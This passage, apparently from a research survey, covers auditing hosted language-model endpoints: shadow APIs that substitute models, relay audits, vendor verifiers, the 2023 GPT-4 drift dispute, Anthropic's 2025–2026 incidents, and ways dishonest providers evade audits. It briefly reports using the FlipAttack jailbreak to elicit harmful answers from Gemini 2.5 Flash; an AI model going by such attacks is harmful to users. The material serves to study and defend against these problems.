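Hosts also differ in ways these tests don't measure. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats an endpoint's price, speed, reliability and usable context length as part of the service, along with the model. In its sample of open-weight endpoints, no host was best at everything, and customers could gain by routing requests between hosts.

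### Shadow APIs in research papers

Unofficial resellers, or shadow APIs, offer access in regions where the official service is unavailable. They don't disclose their suppliers, so customers often can't tell where their requests go. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*.

The researchers searched code released with papers from two major conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called language model APIs, 21 used at least one shadow API. By tracing the addresses of these APIs to other code repositories, the researchers identified 17 services that appeared in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

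They audited three of the services, labeled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which gave 24 endpoints to compare with the official APIs.

LLMmap, the fingerprinting method with eight queries, identified the wrong model on 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%). On three more, it identified the right model, but the endpoint's fingerprint was unusually far from the official one. The researchers also ran the Hamming test on up to four benchmarks per model, and it rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons. At the test's 5% level, about three rejections would be expected by chance.

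| Service | Wrong model according to LLMmap | Rejections by the Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 8 | 19 of 22 |
| E | 2 of 8 | 7 of 22 |
| H | 4 of 8 | 14 of 22 |

To check the methods, the researchers built six endpoints, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the claimed model 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. The Hamming test had a similar false-alarm rate but missed the substitutes 19% of the time. These error rates are far too low to explain the field results, though the test endpoints may not have reproduced everything a reseller does to a request.

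The fingerprints are less reliable as evidence of which model replaced the original. In four of the 11 failures, LLMmap named a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller would be unlikely to save money by making such a swap, although service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and returned answers that resembled those of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

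LLMmap's strangest match was at services A and E, where it identified the GPT-5 endpoints as GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. These endpoints scored 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A nine-billion-parameter model is unlikely to come that close to GPT-5, so LLMmap probably picked the nearest entry in its database and the endpoints were serving a model other than GLM-4-9B. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that a substitute can perform about as well as the original on standard tasks. The Hamming test also rejected both endpoints, so their answers probably did differ from GPT-5's.

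A better-supported case is GPT-4o mini at service H, which LLMmap identified as Qwen2.5-7B. The Hamming test rejected the endpoint on both benchmarks, and its mathematics score fell sharply. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 44.6% for the real GPT-4o mini. On AIME, the mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o mini 14.4%. A customer who checked only the science questions would probably not have noticed the swap.

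### When the fingerprint matches but accuracy falls

LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37% at each service, compared with 83.8% on the official API. On a legal reasoning task, its accuracy was 40 to 43 points lower at the services than on the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services provided the real model but disabled or limited its reasoning to save money.

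The three services also agreed with the official answers at almost the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time. Such similar figures are unlikely to be a coincidence. The companies may have bought access from the same supplier, or their software may have mishandled the same setting. Eleven of the 17 services run on the same open-source reselling program or its derivatives.

The Hamming test can miss a large drop in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on AIME was 40 points lower at service A than on the official API, but the test did not reject equality on that benchmark. LLMmap also found a match. Long chains of mathematical reasoning vary so much from one answer to the next that a position-by-position comparison may have little power, even when the final answers are much worse.

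Such differences can also distort safety research. In one test, researchers used a technique called FlipAttack to get Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer harmful requests. The average harmfulness score was 0.90 for the official API's answers and about 0.67 for the shadow APIs' answers, so a study that relied on a shadow API would have made the official model look safer than it was.

The researchers didn't contact the services, to avoid influencing their behavior, so no operator has confirmed or denied a substitution. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between the advertised name and the fingerprint, but they say the mismatch doesn't establish intent.

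### Relays for the newest models

*What the Middleman Delivers* describes an audit of 20 relays, services that forward requests to other companies' models. Each relay offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more. The researchers chose questions that the official model answered correctly but several cheaper models got wrong. They then compared each relay's accuracy with the official model's accuracy, measured at the same time so that a change in the official model wouldn't count against the relay.

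The test flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays for at least one model, and two of the ten more expensive ones. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and lost accuracy among their 24 endpoints. Both samples are too small to settle whether customers who pay more are more likely to get the real model.

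The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. It flagged six relays both times, but the result changed for seven of the 35 combinations. Either some relays had changed in the meantime or some results were close to the test's threshold.

The audit also checked tool calls and token counts, which a comparison of answers can't show. Four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had disabled tools, but none did so in the second. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. One of these relays let the researchers check their account balance, which showed that it had charged them for the extra tokens. The count alone doesn't show whether a relay added text or just reported a higher number.

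Wang and colleagues used the same signal in an audit of nine open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter. Five reported more prompt tokens than the researchers had counted, which suggests a hidden system prompt. The Hamming test flagged all five. The tool-choice and rank-based tests also flagged one of them, a Llama-3.2-3B endpoint with 25 extra tokens. The added text could explain these results even if every endpoint was serving the right model.

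### Why the rates differ

The audits measure different things, so their rates don't form a trend. The first, fourth and fifth rows of the table give the share that failed a comparison with a trusted source, while the second and third count changes over time.

| Audit | Sample | Result | Evidence beyond the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 31 Llama endpoints | 35% differed from Meta's weights | None from providers before publication |
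| Logprob tracking, 2025 | 189 endpoints that return logprobs | 0.86 changes per endpoint-year | Two providers replied without details |
| B3IT | 53 mostly cheap endpoints with border inputs | About 2.4 changes per endpoint-year | One match in a changelog |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 24 endpoints at three shadow APIs | 46% failed the fingerprint test | Accuracy, response times and token counts |
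| *What the Middleman Delivers* | 20 relays, not chosen at random | 45% flagged for at least one model | A second round of tests |

The studies differ in their thresholds as well as their samples. Gao and colleagues accepted two precisions and required repeated rejections at the 1% level, while Zhang and colleagues used single tests at 5%. The relay audit includes an explicit warning against pooling its rates with those of other studies. None of these samples represents the whole market, and the shadow API figures in particular are not evidence about the official services.

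The two studies by Chauvin and colleagues reported 45 changes in total, only one of which has a documented cause. The others may well be real, but nobody can calculate how many are false alarms without a record of what the providers did.

*API-TAIL* (2026) estimated how often its test raises false alarms by running it on 26 OpenRouter endpoints believed to serve the advertised model, either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The test scores how unlikely each answer is under the advertised model and allows for ordinary differences in settings. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every endpoint, though this estimate assumes that the endpoints did serve the advertised model. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 cases.

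### Verification tools from model developers

Developers of open-weight models have a reason to check other companies' endpoints, since customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, from Moonshot AI, says that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check this, so Moonshot released an open-source test that focuses on tool calls.

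EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a test that sends a host the same conversations and tool definitions that Moonshot used on its own API, then compares whether and how the model called a tool in each case. One measure is the F1 score, which is 1 when the host calls a tool on exactly the same prompts as the official API and falls with missed or unnecessary calls. If the official API calls a tool on 500 prompts and the host on 450, with 420 in common, the score is $2 \times 420 / (500 + 450) = 0.88$.

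Such a test can lead to a fix. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used it to investigate Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM. The post recommends versions of the model with updated chat templates. A host could therefore have failed the test while running the right weights with an older template.

Moonshot later expanded the project. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published alongside the Kimi K2.6 model, reports that many complaints about low benchmark scores came from users or hosts choosing the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by enforcing a temperature of 1 in its API's reasoning mode. It still found widespread differences between its own API and third-party hosts, and built a new verifier with six checks:

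- whether the host enforces the required settings, which it must do before the other tests begin
- a five-minute test of reading text in images
- a broader test of image inputs
- AIME 2025, whose long answers can expose quantization and faults in the KV cache
- tool calls, including whether they have the correct format
- a programming test in which the model works as an agent, which Moonshot has not released

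A complete run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so the verifier is better suited to approving a new deployment than to hourly monitoring. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models for testing and plans a public leaderboard of the results. Moonshot has the best reference for its own models, but it also competes with the hosts it ranks.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, released by Tencent's security researchers, that can test models from more than one developer. The tool measures both average and extreme deviations from the reference. For the average, it repeats short, constrained prompts and estimates the answer probabilities from the counts. For the extremes, it generates long answers in separate runs and examines the most improbable ones. Across seven snapshots of hosted models, the size of the extreme deviations depended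 on the route a request took, which an average alone could have hidden.

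## What does an alarm mean, and which changes go unnoticed?

An alarm is evidence that an endpoint's answers no longer come from the reference distribution. An alarm alone does not show whether the answers have become worse or what caused the change, which is what customers usually want to know.

### Different answers and worse answers

In the 2024 audit of Llama endpoints, the Hamming MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between endpoints on programming tasks. Gao and colleagues found several pairs that were far apart in MMD but almost equal in accuracy, often because both solved fewer than 10% of the tasks. In one pair, Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B returned code that didn't work, while a 4-bit copy of the same model returned nonsense such as "simulation" followed by a row of exclamation marks.

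The MMD also does not distinguish improvement from decline. An endpoint that solves more tasks than the reference can be as far from it as one that solves fewer.

If the tasks have automatic tests, the auditor can choose a kernel that looks only at correctness. Let the kernel be 1 if both answers pass and 0 otherwise. For a single prompt, the MMD is then

$$(p - q)^2,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of reference and endpoint answers that pass. Changes in wording no longer matter. The sign is still missing, though, and gains on some prompts add to losses on others instead of canceling them. An auditor who wants to claim that a model got worse needs a test that counts gains against losses, such as the paired test of Kübler and colleagues.

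### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known dispute over this distinction began in July 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The snapshots had different names, so nobody needed a test to know that the model had changed. The table gives the GPT-4 results from the paper's October 2023 revision.

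| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" in an interval | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Code that passes its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| The same code without the text around it | 52% | 70% |
| Questions answered through an agent program | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion questions that received an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |

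Some of the largest changes came from formatting. The June version put Markdown quotation marks around its code, and the automatic judge rejected it. With the marks removed, the June code solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March code, but with only 50 problems this difference could be chance (p is about 0.06 in a two-proportion test). Formatting also contributed to the gain on the agent questions. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the agent program couldn't read it.

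Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and that this partly explained the other changes. On one test, which asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the share of answers that followed the instruction fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalized the first letter.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied to the first version of the paper in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish capability, which a model acquires in months of expensive pre-training, from behavior, which developers regularly adjust by fine-tuning. A model can keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt. They pointed out that the first version did not check whether the code was correct after removing the extra text, and that all 500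 numbers in its prime test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always called them prime and the June GPT-4 nearly always called them composite. In their view, both versions were guessing, and only the favored guess had changed.

The revised paper added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84.0%, but these composites were very different from the critics'. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes greater than 30. The revised paper drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a prime factor below 30. A program that labeled a number composite if it was even or ended in 5, and prime otherwise, would score about 84% on the revised test and label all of the critics' composites prime. GPT-4 may not have worked this way, since the reasoning was mostly sound in eight answers that the researchers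 read. But a model can score 84% without being able to test for primes, so a drop from that score doesn't show that it lost the ability.

Both sides agree that the June version often ignored the request to think step by step. The average answer to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. In slides for an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) say that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability. They accept that this is little comfort to a developer whose product has stopped working. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

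The comparison is good evidence that an update can break working software, but weak evidence that GPT-4 lost ability. A test of equal distributions would have raised an alarm whether or not it had. The medical exam shows that an accuracy score can change much less than the answers do. GPT-4's score fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's score fell by less than 1 point, while 27.9% of its answers changed.

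### New weights or new hardware?

Updating the weights and moving to new GPUs can both shift token probabilities slightly, and the test statistic doesn't show which one happened. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes how large the effect of new hardware can be. The researchers sent 100 prompts to several API services, always taking the most probable token, and compared the answers with those from their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. No answer matched exactly. Even on their own machines, the same model's logprobs varied with the GPU type and the version of the serving software.

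Settings can have the same effect. If the provider doesn't disclose the temperature, a low benchmark score could mean a weaker model or a higher temperature.

After an alarm, the auditor can run further tests to narrow the cause.

| Follow-up | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reported token counts for fixed prompts | Every count rises by the same amount | A new system prompt or chat template |
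| Repeat the test at several temperatures | Only one temperature is affected | The sampling code |
| Test the same model at another host | Only one host has changed | That host's software, hardware or settings |
| Send both short and long prompts | Only one length is affected | Routing to different servers |
| Run a fingerprint test such as LLMmap | The closest match is a different model | A substitution |
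| For open weights, run likely alterations locally | One altered copy matches the endpoint | That alteration, or one with similar effects |

None of these results is conclusive. A change that appears at every host could still come from shared software rather than new weights. For a closed model, an outsider may be unable to tell a light fine-tune from a new arithmetic routine unless the provider explains the change.

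### Bugs that reached some requests

A real change can look confusing from outside. For example, Anthropic traced complaints to three infrastructure bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025.

The first began on August 5, when a router sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic raised the share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour two days later. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Because all three platforms offered the same model, an auditor who compared them could have suspected a serving problem.

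A fault that affects a small share of requests can still reach many customers. If 0.8% of requests go wrong independently, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the incident had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server was likely to stay there. An auditor was therefore more likely to reach a wrong server with separate requests than with the same number of messages in one conversation. In the worst hour, 15 separate requests had a 93% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, compared with 16% for 15 messages in a conversation that never changed servers. Detection would take many more than 15 requests unless the bad answers were obviously different.

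The second fault, which began on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. A test that averages over all tokens could easily miss this, but a simple search for unexpected alphabets would find it. Anthropic has since added such a check.

The third fault was in the compiler that translates code for Google's TPU chips. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

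Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers cannot directly verify this, but the faults Anthropic describes explain why some of them saw serious problems while others saw none.

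### Changes outside the API

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse, this time mostly in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three product changes and says that these changes did not affect the API.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
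| Caching bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 |
| System prompt that limited the length of answers | April 16 | April 20 |

Claude Code sends its requests to the same API that other developers use. Lowering the default effort changed a setting in those requests, and the new system prompt changed their text. Claude Code therefore sent a different $x$, but the endpoint's probabilities $P(y \mid x)$, which define sameness, did not change. An auditor who sent fixed requests to the API would have correctly found no change.

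To detect such changes, an auditor has to test the product itself, for example by having Claude Code complete fixed programming tasks and recording the version number. Even then, the caching bug would have been easy to miss. Anthropic meant the program to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it did so again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A monitor that starts a new session for each test would never trigger the bug. Anthropic's code reviews and automated tests also failed to catch it, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

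The system prompt told Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means a fall from, say, 80% to 77%, detecting it reliably takes about 2,900 independent answers from each version. Anthropic singled out this result from several evaluations, which makes it less convincing, although the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

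Claude Code did display a message about the lower effort setting, but most users kept the new default. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, 2026) reports that a subscriber has since filed a proposed class action in a California federal court. The subscriber alleges that Anthropic reduced customers' access to Claude and made "backend decisions" that degraded it. These allegations don't establish anything about the three changes in the table.

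### When the users change

Users noticed both Anthropic incidents before the company's evaluations detected them. But complaints can increase even when the model hasn't changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can prefer either answer, call a tie or say both are bad.

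The researchers selected 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models with fixed versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

If the models had been getting worse at different rates, their ranking should have shifted. In the 2024 data, which contain 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen between May and December 2023, the first months of the data, but there were few votes in that period.

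The study also tested whether the pool of voters had changed. Among votes from the same network address, which stands in for a person, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. Among first votes, the share rose by 1.25 points for each month later that a voter arrived. People had probably become used to better AI, though the researchers had no record of which other systems the voters had used.

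Harder questions could have the same effect. The rise was still 1.30 points a month for easy, single-message prompts in English, but the data contain no prompt text, so the researchers had to judge difficulty from labels. To check for changes in the serving software, they looked at dated models whose answers stayed a stable length. The rise there was smaller, at 0.97 points a month. A change in the voters is therefore the most plausible main cause, but its exact size is uncertain. The data end in August 2024, well before either Anthropic incident.

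Anyone who tracked these ratings model by model would have concluded that 17 of the 18 most-judged models had declined. To correct for this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly rise for each model from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that rise from the model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The anchor answers used to detect drift in an automatic grader work on the same principle.

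A company can apply this to complaints by checking whether they rise for one model or for all. Sudden jumps and specific symptoms are also more informative than a general sense of decline. In 2025, negative reports about Claude spiked on August 29, the day of the traffic change. Users also reported Thai characters in English answers, which couldn't have been a result of their standards rising.

### Providers who try to pass the test

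Unlike a bug or an update, a dishonest provider's substitution can be designed to escape detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* analyzes several ways a provider could do this.

The simplest way for a provider to avoid detection is to use the cheaper model for only some requests. In simulations with two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, an 8-bit copy replaced the original on a varying share of requests. When that share fell to 20%, the Hamming test's power dropped to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. The auditor can compensate by collecting many more answers. The provider also gives up most of its savings at that share.

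Recognizing the auditor is a greater threat because it lets the provider keep nearly all the savings. A provider that can spot benchmark questions or other familiar test prompts can answer them with the real model, or with that model's stored answers, and serve everyone else a cheaper model. If audits make up one request in 1,000, it can use the cheaper model for the other 999. Larger samples don't help, since every answer the auditor receives is genuine.

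The cheapest change detectors are the easiest for a provider to recognize, because their repeated one-token requests stand out from ordinary traffic. Prompts drawn from real work and sent from ordinary customer accounts are harder to recognize, but they cost more and rule out some of the most sensitive tests. The choice depends on what the auditor suspects, since border inputs work well for catching an honest provider's unannounced update but poorly for catching fraud.

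Providers can also return less information. After researchers showed that they could reconstruct a model's full set of logits through one API setting, several major providers removed or restricted it. They may have had good reasons, such as protecting their models from theft, but the change left auditors with less evidence.

Some substitutions are very hard to detect from text alone. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers each from original models and their 8-bit copies were between 48.7% and 51.7% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Benchmarks did little better. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. Customers may not care about so small a loss, but they are still paying for a model they didn't receive.

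### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

To earn trust, a provider could supply evidence with its answers, such as a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can't later pass off another model's answer as the committed model's, so it can no longer hide a substitution by mixing models or recognizing auditors.

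The obstacle is the amount of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by MobileNet, a small image-recognition model. That figure is too old to be a good guide to current speeds, but a language model performs far more arithmetic per token than MobileNet does per prediction. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes the overhead for large language models as substantial.

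Secure hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which program and data it has loaded, and the customer checks the signature. Nvidia builds this into its recent data-center GPUs. The researchers ran Llama-3-8B on an H100 GPU with and without the protection:

| | Without | With | Cost |
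|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, 1 request | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |

A busy provider would lose little output. But the test covered a small model on one GPU, and the largest models run on many chips. The customer also has to trust the chip's maker and needs published reference codes for the weights and the serving software, which is simplest when both are public. For a closed model, a matching code can show that the weights are the same as last month's. It can show that they are the weights tested in an earlier evaluation only if the evaluator recorded the code at the time.

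Neither method shows that the program works properly. Signed hardware would have confirmed that Anthropic's servers were running the intended sampling code in August 2025, even though a compiler fault was making that code return wrong tokens. It could have exposed the misrouted requests if the signed statement had included each server's configuration. For the Claude Code changes of 2026, every signature would have been valid, because the API was correctly answering the requests it received.
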